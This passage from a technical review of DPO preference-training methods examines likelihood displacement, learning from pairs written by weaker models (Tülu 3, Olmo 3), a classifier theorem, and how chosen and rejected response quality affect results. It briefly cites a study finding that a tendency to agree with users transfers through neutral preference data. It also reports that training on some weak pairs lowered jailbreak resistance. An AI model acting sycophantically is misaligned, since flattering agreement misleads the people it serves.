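| PRO | Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 18.36 | 20.21 |
| PRO | Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| PRO | Mistral 7B | IFEval | 19.22 | 29.02 |

The DPO-Shift gains are smaller than the noise in the scores. Of the 16 settings Yang and colleagues tried for each model, only seven beat DPO with Llama and only three with Qwen. For Llama, raising $f$ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered the score from 6.74 to 6.44, a bigger change than the best setting's gain over DPO. The results for small $f$ are more consistent. Both models did worse than DPO at every fixed value from 0.5 to 0.65, although these settings restored likelihood the most.

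Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1. However, their judge considered how close each response was to the dataset's reference answer. This favours a method that keeps the dataset's chosen responses likely, whether or not its answers are better.

Bounded-DPO scored highest at both model sizes, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once and IFEval has 541 prompts, so gains of one or two points could be due to chance. DPO-Positive, which also keeps the chosen response near or above its reference likelihood, was slightly worse than DPO on the larger model.

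The largest gain was PRO's on IFEval. Guo and colleagues took each method's best result across several values of beta, so a poor choice of beta for DPO does not explain the gain. But PRO was no better than DPO on ARC, and on AlpacaEval 2 its advantage disappeared without the length adjustment (19.56 against 19.80). KTO and NCA, two other methods that don't rely on the gap between paired responses, also did well on IFEval, scoring about 26.

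Length may account for part of this pattern. When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on Anthropic's dialogue pairs with beta at 0.1, the DPO model's answers became much longer during training and its win rate fell sharply. The PRO model's answer length and win rate stayed nearly constant. Because PRO holds both responses near their reference likelihoods, it also limits how far the model drifts overall, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of keeping chosen responses likely.

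*Gradient-Gated DPO* gives detailed evidence on likelihood but little on quality. In its Pythia runs with gating, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 1.17 or 1.30, depending on the version of the gate, instead of falling as it did under DPO. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell by only 1.42 or 3.86, compared with 27.55 under DPO. The margin was much smaller than DPO's, at 8.48 or 8.90. Cal-DPO, an earlier method that pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, did nearly as well without a gate, with a rise of 1.03 for chosen responses and a fall of 3.02 for unrelated ones.

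The researchers added gates to DPO and three other losses, then had GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compare the quality of the results with that of the ungated versions. The gated models won all 32 comparisons, with 52.0% to 68.7% of the votes. All the comparisons used the same 30 prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 32 independent tests. Half of them involved LLaMA 7B. Under plain DPO, the likelihood of that model's chosen responses had barely changed on the dialogue pairs (−0.06) and had risen on UltraFeedback (+1.13). There was almost no fall to reverse, so any improvement in that model probably came from something else, such as weaker pressure on rejected responses or slower saturation of the loss.

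A wider comparison suggests that few of these gains are reliable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a study by Li that tested 20 variants of DPO and found none better than the original after a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when more comparisons are made. The correction can hide small real gains, but it probably wouldn't hide a large, general one.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries with DPO, 99.99% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data became even less likely in the second. With their loss, SquaredPO, only 10.91% did. This shows that the decline can be avoided, but not that avoiding it improves the summaries.

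*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* found that a small set of outlier tokens accounts for much of the change in likelihood. This helps explain how a response can become much less likely overall while the model keeps nearly everything it learned about how to write it. Suppose a 100-token response loses 20 in log-probability. If the drop is spread evenly, every token becomes about 18% less likely. If five tokens lose 4 each, those five become about 55 times less likely and the other 95 do not change.

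The paper adds a term that keeps the combined length-adjusted likelihood of the two responses steady. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reports relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. The term made the likelihood of chosen responses fall less overall, and particularly among the outlier tokens. Some of the benefit may therefore come from protecting those few tokens, an effect that is not visible in a response's total log-probability.

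## Training a stronger model on pairs from weaker ones

DPO can improve a model even when neither response in a pair came from a stronger model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained models on such pairs. Most of the models improved, and on some benchmarks they overtook the model that had written the chosen responses. Developers usually pay for strong models to produce and rank responses because they assume that chosen responses should be better than anything the model being trained can already write.

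### The hypothesis and its two conditions

"Delta" is the paper's word for the quality gap. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the usefulness of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever standard the developers care about, and let $M$ be the model they want to improve. The hypothesis is that natural preference pairs exist, with $\mu(x,y_w) > \mu(x,y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

- **Low absolute utility:** the chosen response is no better than what $M$ can already produce, so SFT on it harms $M$ or at best does not help.
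- **Extrapolated gain:** preference training on the pair improves $M$ beyond the quality of the chosen response.

An earlier paper, *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, had similarly found that a weaker model's alignment behaviour could transfer to a stronger model and even become more pronounced.

The hypothesis is only that such pairs exist, so a single good example would confirm it. It does not imply that every positive gap helps, or that the quality of chosen responses never matters. Geng and colleagues studied those broader questions experimentally.

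Their DPO runs used a version of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\frac{g_w}{|y_w|} - \beta\,\frac{g_l}{|y_l|}\right)$$

Like the standard loss, it leaves absolute likelihood open, but the change that cancels is now one of equal size per token.

### Weak answers and a smaller sibling

The researchers began with UltraFeedback and removed every response written by a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo and left Vicuna-33B, rated 1,091, as the strongest source. They then took two Llama models rated higher than Vicuna-33B and trained them on the remaining data, using either DPO on the pairs or SFT on the chosen responses alone.

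In a second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the chosen responses itself, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the rejected ones. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

| Trained model | Pairs | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
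| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The two methods differ most on IFEval. With the weak UltraFeedback data, SFT lowered the 8B model's score from 78.2 to 59.9, while DPO raised it to 81.1.

However, the UltraFeedback pairs had some strengths. GPT-4, a strong judge, labelled them. The chosen response was also the best of several for each prompt, and some chosen responses may have been as good as anything Llama would have written.

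The sibling experiment avoids both problems. It used no judge, and the chosen responses matched the trained model's ability because they were its own greedy responses, generated by taking the most likely token at every step. Making such a response more likely does not change the model's greedy response to that prompt, so the model could learn little from the chosen response alone.

The gain was only 0.4 points, and about half of it came from IFEval, but seven of the eight benchmarks improved. When the researchers reversed the labels, making the 3B model's responses the chosen ones, the average fell to 63.2. The benefit therefore came from the direction of the preference, not from DPO training in general.

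### From six bold headings to eighty-one

In one test, Geng and colleagues used the number of bold section headings in a response as an exact measure of quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote responses with a set number of headings, and a program checked the count. The researchers then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and asked it to include bold sections in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings written afterwards |
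|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings made the model write fewer headings, because it already wrote about six. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two made it write far more. Reversing the preference nearly eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the count almost unchanged.

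This meets both conditions of the hypothesis by a wide margin, but it also shows a danger, because the trained model put nearly every word in bold. A preference for three headings over two shows that more is better but not how many are enough, and someone who prefers three to two might still dislike ten. The result counts as an improvement only because the researchers defined quality as a number with no upper limit.

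SFT on examples with nine headings also overshot, to 24.6 headings. So DPO is not the only method that can go beyond its training examples, although SFT did so only when the examples had more headings than the model usually wrote.

### Replacing the strong models in Tülu 3

The largest test used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. Its preference data cover about 271,000 prompts. Models as large as Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B wrote responses, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Tülu 3's developers then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT.

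Geng and colleagues kept the starting model, removed duplicate prompts and replaced the responses. A small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. Instead of using a judge, they assumed the larger model's response was better. With a 3-billion-parameter model writing the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

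| Pairs | Chosen model's own score | Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 instead of 4.44. The 0.4-point lead is too small to count as a win. Most of it comes from AlpacaEval 2, and the 63.4 is the best of five runs with different random seeds. (Tülu 3's developers also picked the best of several runs.)

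Qwen 3B was about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average, but their strengths differed widely.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 3B | Tülu before DPO | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| GSM8K | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| IFEval | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
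| DROP (reading comprehension) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |

Qwen 3B started ahead of Tülu on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and those seven account for about 85% of the total gain. On MATH, where Qwen 3B scored twice as high, the improvement could be ordinary learning from a better model. IFEval is the clearest case of a gain from a weaker model. The AlpacaEval 2 result also supports extrapolation, because Tülu finished with twice Qwen 3B's score.

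The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B gave a smaller gain but are better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 1.5B scored 11.4 points below Tülu on average and was ahead only on MATH. Excluding MATH, Tülu's average still rose by just over one point, although its two coding scores fell.

Further tests changed one part of the recipe at a time. When GPT-4o relabelled the best weak pairs, it agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave 62.9 instead of 63.4. The method therefore seems to work despite considerable disagreement about individual pairs. It also worked with SimPO, a related loss that uses no reference model, reaching 62.4. Starting from OLMo-2-7B-SFT, the method raised the average from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

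### A larger model can be worse in some ways

Size predicts general ability better than it predicts safety. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, Qwen 3B averaged 57.6 and Qwen 1.5B averaged 71.1, so the chosen responses came from the 3B model, which was easier to jailbreak. After training on these pairs, Tülu's average fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that the score fell because Tülu learned from the difference between the two Qwen models, and the pairs favoured the less safe one.

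That can only be part of the explanation. Llama 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet training on their pairs also lowered Tülu's average, to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. All these datasets used the same prompts, which the researchers suspect did little to elicit responses that differed in safety. All the models' scores for refusing plainly unsafe requests stayed within a point of where they began.

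*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied pairs built the same way and found that a tendency to agree with the user can also pass to the trained model through neutral data.

### How wide a gap, and how good a chosen response

To find out how much the quality gap matters, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for every pairing of the seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger model always wrote the chosen response. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared the average gap in each dataset with Tülu's performance after training on it.

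Performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 dataset fell on the same curve, although its developers had built it very differently. That dataset and the Qwen 3B pairs both had gaps above 0.55, which helps explain why they gave similar results.

The levelling-off may be due to the kinds of faults that widen the gap. Responses from the 0.5B model averaged about 1,300 tokens, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. An 8-billion-parameter model rarely has such faults, so it has little to learn from avoiding them.

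The researchers also grouped the datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and took the best result in each group. SFT improved Tülu only when the responses came from a stronger model, and it helped more as that model got better. DPO improved Tülu even when the chosen responses came from weaker models, but once the model writing them was about as good as Tülu, better responses added little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model, though Tülu had already had SFT on strong responses and may have had little to gain from more.

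Taking the best result favours the larger models because they have more chances to do well. The 72B model is the chosen model in six datasets, and the 3B model in only two. The larger models still did not do much better, which strengthens the finding that the quality of the chosen responses stops mattering much.

The design cannot fully separate the gap from the quality of the two responses. Once the chosen model is fixed, the only way to widen the gap is to use a worse rejected model, so the curve might partly reflect a benefit from poor rejected responses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) also note in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the result conflicts with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters more.

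### Pairs that helped less or did harm

Three of the 21 datasets did not fit the pattern. Training on 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs helped, but less than expected from the size of the gap. Geng and colleagues think this is because the 1.5B model was the only chosen model substantially weaker than Tülu. If so, chosen responses must reach a minimum quality before the gap becomes the main influence. The evidence for this threshold is limited, because only one dataset had chosen responses that weak.

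Tülu got worse only when it was trained on pairs in which the chosen response came from the 72B model and the rejected one from the 32B or 14B model. In both cases, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. The researchers suggest that such a fall does the most damage when both responses are much better than those of the model being trained, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

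This explanation fits the distinction between benign and catastrophic displacement, but it can't be complete. The 32B and 14B models were also both much stronger than Tülu, yet training on 32B-over-14B pairs did not make Tülu worse than it was before training. A fall in both likelihoods is also not harmful in itself, since summarisation models improved while their chosen responses became less likely.

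The size of the gap probably matters too. The largest Qwen models are likely to write answers of similar quality, so the size rule would often label the better response as rejected. The differences that remain after averaging could be mostly stylistic. Geng and colleagues leave open which properties of a gap, apart from its size, make it useful.

### Strong chosen responses in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a later family of open models, helps separate the effect of strong responses from that of a narrow gap. Ivison worked on both projects, so the test is not fully independent. To train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the developers paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

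| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 |
| Olmo before training | 70.3 |
| Olmo after SFT on chosen responses | 64.5 |
| Olmo after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The chosen responses came from a much stronger model, yet SFT on them made Olmo worse on every benchmark. The developers suspect that the chosen responses were weaker than those Olmo had already learned from. The failure of SFT therefore doesn't prove that the chosen responses are below the model's own level. This experiment confirms that DPO can improve a model with responses that don't help in SFT, but it doesn't show that DPO can take a model beyond those responses, since 72.9 is well below 83.2.

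Olmo's developers first tried to modernise an older dataset for a version of the model that answers without lengthy reasoning. They used better models to write the responses and a better judge to rank them. DPO gave an average score of 55.4 with the new data, compared with 55.5 with the old. They concluded that most of the new responses were so good that the pairs had too little contrast.

Making sure that weak models contributed to every set of responses raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response in the set raised it to 57.4. Pairs with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B gave 57.6 without a judge, and combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4. Strong chosen responses were therefore not a problem when the rejected ones were much worse, which suggests that the narrow gap between chosen and rejected responses was at least part of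 what went wrong with the 72B pairs.

### Two poor teachers and the direction between them

Geng and colleagues also proved that learning from weaker teachers can work in logistic regression. Each classifier is an arrow in $d$-dimensional space, and it labels an input 1 or 0 depending on which side of the plane perpendicular to the arrow the input lies. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution that is the same in all directions, and a true arrow $\theta^*$ gives every input its correct label. A classifier's error rate is then its angle from the true arrow divided by 180 degrees, so a classifier 36 degrees away is right 80% of the time.

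A student classifier learns from two teachers. For each input, the better teacher's label is the chosen response and the worse teacher's label is the rejected one. The loss is minus the difference in the student's log-probabilities for the two labels, and one training step on an input $x$ moves the student by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(y_w - y_l)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the teachers agree, the student does not move. Averaged over all inputs, the steps point along the difference between the teachers' arrows, each scaled to length 1:

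$$v = \frac{\theta_w}{\|\theta_w\|} - \frac{\theta_l}{\|\theta_l\|}$$

If $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_l$ are the cosines of the chosen and rejected teachers' angles from the truth, then $\langle v, \theta^*\rangle = \alpha_w - \alpha_l$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better. The difference between the teachers then points partly towards the truth, when both are worse than the student or even worse than chance.

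The rest of $v$ points sideways and can do harm. Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, which puts them 36, 54 and 72 degrees from the truth. In two dimensions, each teacher can be wrong on the same side as the student or on the other side. Let the student be to the right of the truth.

| Better teacher | Worse teacher | Direction of $v$ | Student at first |
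|---|---|---|---|
| 54° right | 72° right | 27° left | Improves |
| 54° left | 72° right | 81° left | Improves |
| 54° left | 72° left | 27° right | Improves |
| 54° right | 72° left | 81° right | Gets worse |

In the last row, moving towards the better teacher and away from the worse one pushes the student further to the right, where it is already wrong. The general condition for improvement is

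$$(\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the cosine of the student's angle, $e_0$ is the sideways part of its arrow (scaled to length 1), and $e_v$ is the sideways part of $v$. The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The right side measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In the last row of the table, the signal is 0.10 and the error term is 0.84.

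Such a bad alignment is unlikely in a space with many dimensions, because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 2,000 dimensions, the error term for these accuracies would typically be about 0.01 in size, compared with the same signal of 0.10. Geng and colleagues prove that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student. The rest of the proof shows that training on small random batches stays close enough to the average path if the learning rate is low.

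The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small, and the student must start near the truth and stop training early to get it. If all the sideways errors in this example are at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy can rise from 80% to at most about 80.2%. Training for about twice as long as it takes to reach that peak cancels the gain. With unlimited training, the student would end up pointing along $v$, which is only about 57% accurate, worse than either teacher.

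The geometry also gives a reason to combine several pairs of teachers. If their errors are unrelated, averaging their difference vectors keeps the part that points towards the truth and shrinks the rest. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by training a separate set of add-on weights on pairs from each model family and then merging the sets.

### What the theorem leaves out

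The classifier has only two labels, so when the teachers disagree, a step that makes the rejected label less likely must make the chosen one more likely on that input. A language model can make both responses less likely and move the probability to a third, as happened when training on "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where both log-probabilities fall, as they did with the harmful 72B pairs.

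The theorem also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model, beta or sigmoid, so the average step stays the same however far the student has moved. It predicts larger improvements from wider gaps, but gains levelled off in the language-model experiments. The theorem does not require the chosen teacher to reach any minimum level, although the weaker result with responses from a 1.5B model suggests that language models might require this.

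The assumption that errors are random may be the hardest to carry over to language models. They learn from much of the same text, so a teacher and a student can share habits even with extra dimensions. If the larger teacher is wordier than the smaller one and the student is already too wordy, every pair pushes the student to be wordier still. More data does not average out systematic differences like this, and Curci and colleagues found that pairs from two fixed models often trained worse models than judged responses from many models did.

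Subtracting one teacher from the other removes the mistakes they share, which is why two poor teachers can be useful, but it also removes their shared strengths. Two excellent responses may differ mainly in details unrelated to quality, and the theorem addresses this case only by requiring that the signal exceed the error term. For real language models, no one can check this requirement in advance, because it depends on the direction of the truth, which is unknown.

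## Varying chosen and rejected quality separately

In the experiments with pairs of models, widening the quality gap for a given chosen model required using a worse rejected model. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead sorted individual responses by quality, so they could vary one side of a pair while holding the other fixed. They started from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but concluded that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines how well DPO works and that the quality of the rejected responses matters much less.

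### Five tiers of responses

The researchers took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset. They collected five responses to each prompt from existing datasets and Mistral models. A reward model scored the responses, and the researchers labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. On UltraFeedback, these tiers had average scores of −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a negative score doesn't imply that a response was bad.

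In one design, the rejected response was always the worst and the chosen one varied, while in the other, the chosen response was always the best and the rejected one varied. The table gives the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 scores are adjusted for length, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in score | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval |
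|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 56.1 | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 61.3 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 76.9 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 59.4 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
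| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 | 79.0 | 76.0 |

With the worst response as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response as the chosen one, worsening the rejected response from high to worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5, even though this was the larger change in reward score. The size of the reward gap within each pair can't explain the difference, because best-over-high pairs had the narrowest gap in the table, yet training on them gave a score 7.8 points higher than training on low-over-worst pairs.

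On the four benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2, the two effects are closer in size. Worsening the rejected response raised GSM8K and IFEval by 1.4 points each, while improving the chosen response raised them by 1.1 and 0.9. Averaged over all four, improving the chosen response added 2.9 points and worsening the rejected response added 2.2. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected response changes, but on UltraFeedback three of the five scores rose each time the rejected response got worse.

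On Open Assistant 2, the quality of the chosen response mattered more for IFEval too. The score rose from 66.5 to 72.3 as the chosen response improved, but varied by only 1.3 points as the rejected one changed. However, all of these models scored below their starting point of 74.3, so better chosen responses only made the drop smaller.

### Holding the gap or the chosen response constant

When the rejected response stays the same, a better chosen response also widens the gap. Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two effects.

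| Chosen score | Gap in score | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

Better chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap between chosen and rejected responses was about 3.5, and 7.1 points when it was about 1.4. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses the same added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. The other three benchmarks show the same pattern, so these tests support the researchers' conclusion more strongly than the tiers do.

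Keeping the gap constant meant improving the rejected responses along with the chosen ones. That improvement probably didn't inflate the result, since better rejected responses slightly lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores in the other comparisons.

Pan and colleagues also report that a wider gap adds 3.0 to 4.6 points at constant chosen quality, but chosen quality was not fully constant in those comparisons. The 4.6-point gain comes from comparing chosen scores of −2.98 and −3.56, and the 3.0-point gain from comparing −5.15 and −6.59. In the comparisons with matched gaps, each additional point of chosen score corresponded to 2.3 to 4.0 more points on AlpacaEval 2. At that rate, the difference in chosen quality would account for about a third to a half of the 4.6-point gain and all of the 3.0-point gain.

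All these results depend on how the reward model scores quality, which may resemble how the AlpacaEval 2 judge scores it. Pan and colleagues defend their choice of the reward model with a test on 10,000 prompts where it and an LLM judge ranked responses differently. Training on the reward model's rankings gave better results than training on the judge's.

Another experiment suggests that the source of the responses can matter more than the quality gap between them. For 10% of the prompts, the researchers sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest reward score. If it beat the existing chosen response, it became the chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response. With best-over-low pairs, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, though TruthfulQA fell from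 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% of the pairs worked no better than replacing 10%.

The 4.9-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than the whole effect of varying the rejected tier, even though the new pairs would usually have had narrower gaps. This result fits the idea that rejecting on-policy responses causes less unintended damage. The same change added less than two points when the chosen responses were of lower quality.

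### The optimum as a ratio of two distributions

Pan and colleagues also derive the model that DPO would produce with unlimited data. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in each pair are independent draws. If a pair contains responses $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are

$$\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \frac{\pi_w(a)/\pi_l(a)}{\pi_w(b)/\pi_l(b)}$$

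These are the odds that the Bradley-Terry model gives when the reward of a response is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$. Putting that reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The researchers reach the same result by setting the derivative of the loss to zero, and they stress that it does not require the Bradley-Terry model. But the assumption of independent draws already implies that the labels follow that model.

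Independence often fails, because raters usually compare two candidates and the better one becomes the chosen response. In the earlier example, raters prefer A to B and A to C by 3 to 1 and are evenly split between B and C. If they compare each pair equally often, A makes up half of the chosen responses and a sixth of the rejected ones, while B makes up a quarter of the chosen and five-twelfths of the rejected. With beta at 1, A is five times as likely as B under the ratio formula, but three times as likely at the true DPO optimum. The formula works better for data in which one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. It fits the five tiers less well, since they come from ranking responses to the same prompt.

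Pan and colleagues use the formula to explain why rejected responses may matter little. If two rejected distributions differ only where chosen responses are rare, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability can be tiny there for both. This requires bad responses to be more common among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones.

For example, suppose that beta is 1, the reference model gives excellent, mediocre and terrible responses equal probability, and the chosen responses are 90% excellent, 9% mediocre and 1% terrible. If the rejected responses are 10% excellent, 45% mediocre and 45% terrible, the optimum gives terrible responses a probability of 0.2%. If the rejected responses are instead 10% excellent, 89% mediocre and 1% terrible, that probability is 9.9%, because terrible responses are then as common among the chosen as among the rejected and the data give no reason to avoid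 them. A smaller beta would reduce the difference by magnifying the advantage of excellent responses.

### Does the chosen response set a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues also infer that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. They note that when beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the reference cancels out of the formula and the optimum is the distribution of chosen responses.

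Other cases have no such limit. Suppose, loosely following the experiment with bold headings, that the number of headings in a response has a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. With mean $\lambda$, the probability of $k$ headings is proportional to $\lambda^k/k!$. Let the means be 3 for chosen responses, 2 for rejected ones and 5.9 for the reference model. With beta at 1, the optimum is

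$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(k) \;\propto\; \frac{5.9^k}{k!}\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^k = \frac{8.85^k}{k!}$$

This is a Poisson distribution with a mean of 8.85, which is higher than the chosen, rejected and reference means. In general, the optimal mean is the reference mean multiplied by $(\lambda_w/\lambda_l)^{1/\beta}$. The table gives other cases with $\beta = 1$.

| Mean of chosen | Mean of rejected | Mean of reference | Mean at the optimum |
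|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.9 | 8.85 |
| 30 | 20 | 5.9 | 8.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.9 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3 |

The last row is the case Pan and colleagues describe. The second row shows that making both the chosen and rejected responses ten times as rich in headings changes nothing. Taken literally, the formula makes DPO depend entirely on relative quality, the opposite of their conclusion.

Even with rejected responses from the reference model, the ceiling disappears when beta is below 1. If the chosen mean is 7 and the rejected and reference means are both 5.9, the optimal mean is about 33 at a beta of 0.1, the value used in their experiments.

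We can also solve the formula for the ratio of distributions that would produce a desired model. *Differential Information Distribution* studies a similar question: when preference data encode the update from a reference model to a given target.

The idealised example assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, training that reaches the minimum of the loss, and overlap between chosen and rejected responses. In the real experiment, every chosen response had three headings and every rejected one had two, so the ratio is infinite at three, zero at two and undefined everywhere else. The formula therefore can't predict the 81 headings that the model later wrote.

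A better argument for high-quality chosen responses is that data are limited. With a Poisson mean of 3, only about 0.4% of chosen responses would have nine or more headings, so a real dataset would contain little evidence about responses typical of the optimum. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) similarly argues that if strong chosen responses are rare, DPO receives little direct signal to make them more likely. It therefore recommends better prompts, which make such responses more common.

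*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* notes that when raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal optimum can be the same however often each response is sampled. In that case, adding better responses helps only because real data and training are limited. With more general preferences, sampling can change the ideal optimum.

### What happens to responses outside the data

Pan and colleagues state the coverage argument more formally as a theorem. If a good response never appears in the comparisons, a DPO step leaves its probability unchanged. A response that does appear becomes more likely if it wins more often than the model predicts, and less likely if it wins less often.

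The proof assumes that training can adjust the log-ratio of each response independently, which ignores the requirement that probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example with four tokens, the first token lost more than half its probability although training did not target it.

The proof also ignores shared parameters, which are how a network generalises. By the same approximation as before, one step on a pair changes the log-probability of any other response $y_h$ by

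$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle \nabla_h, \nabla_w\rangle - \langle \nabla_h, \nabla_l\rangle\big)$$

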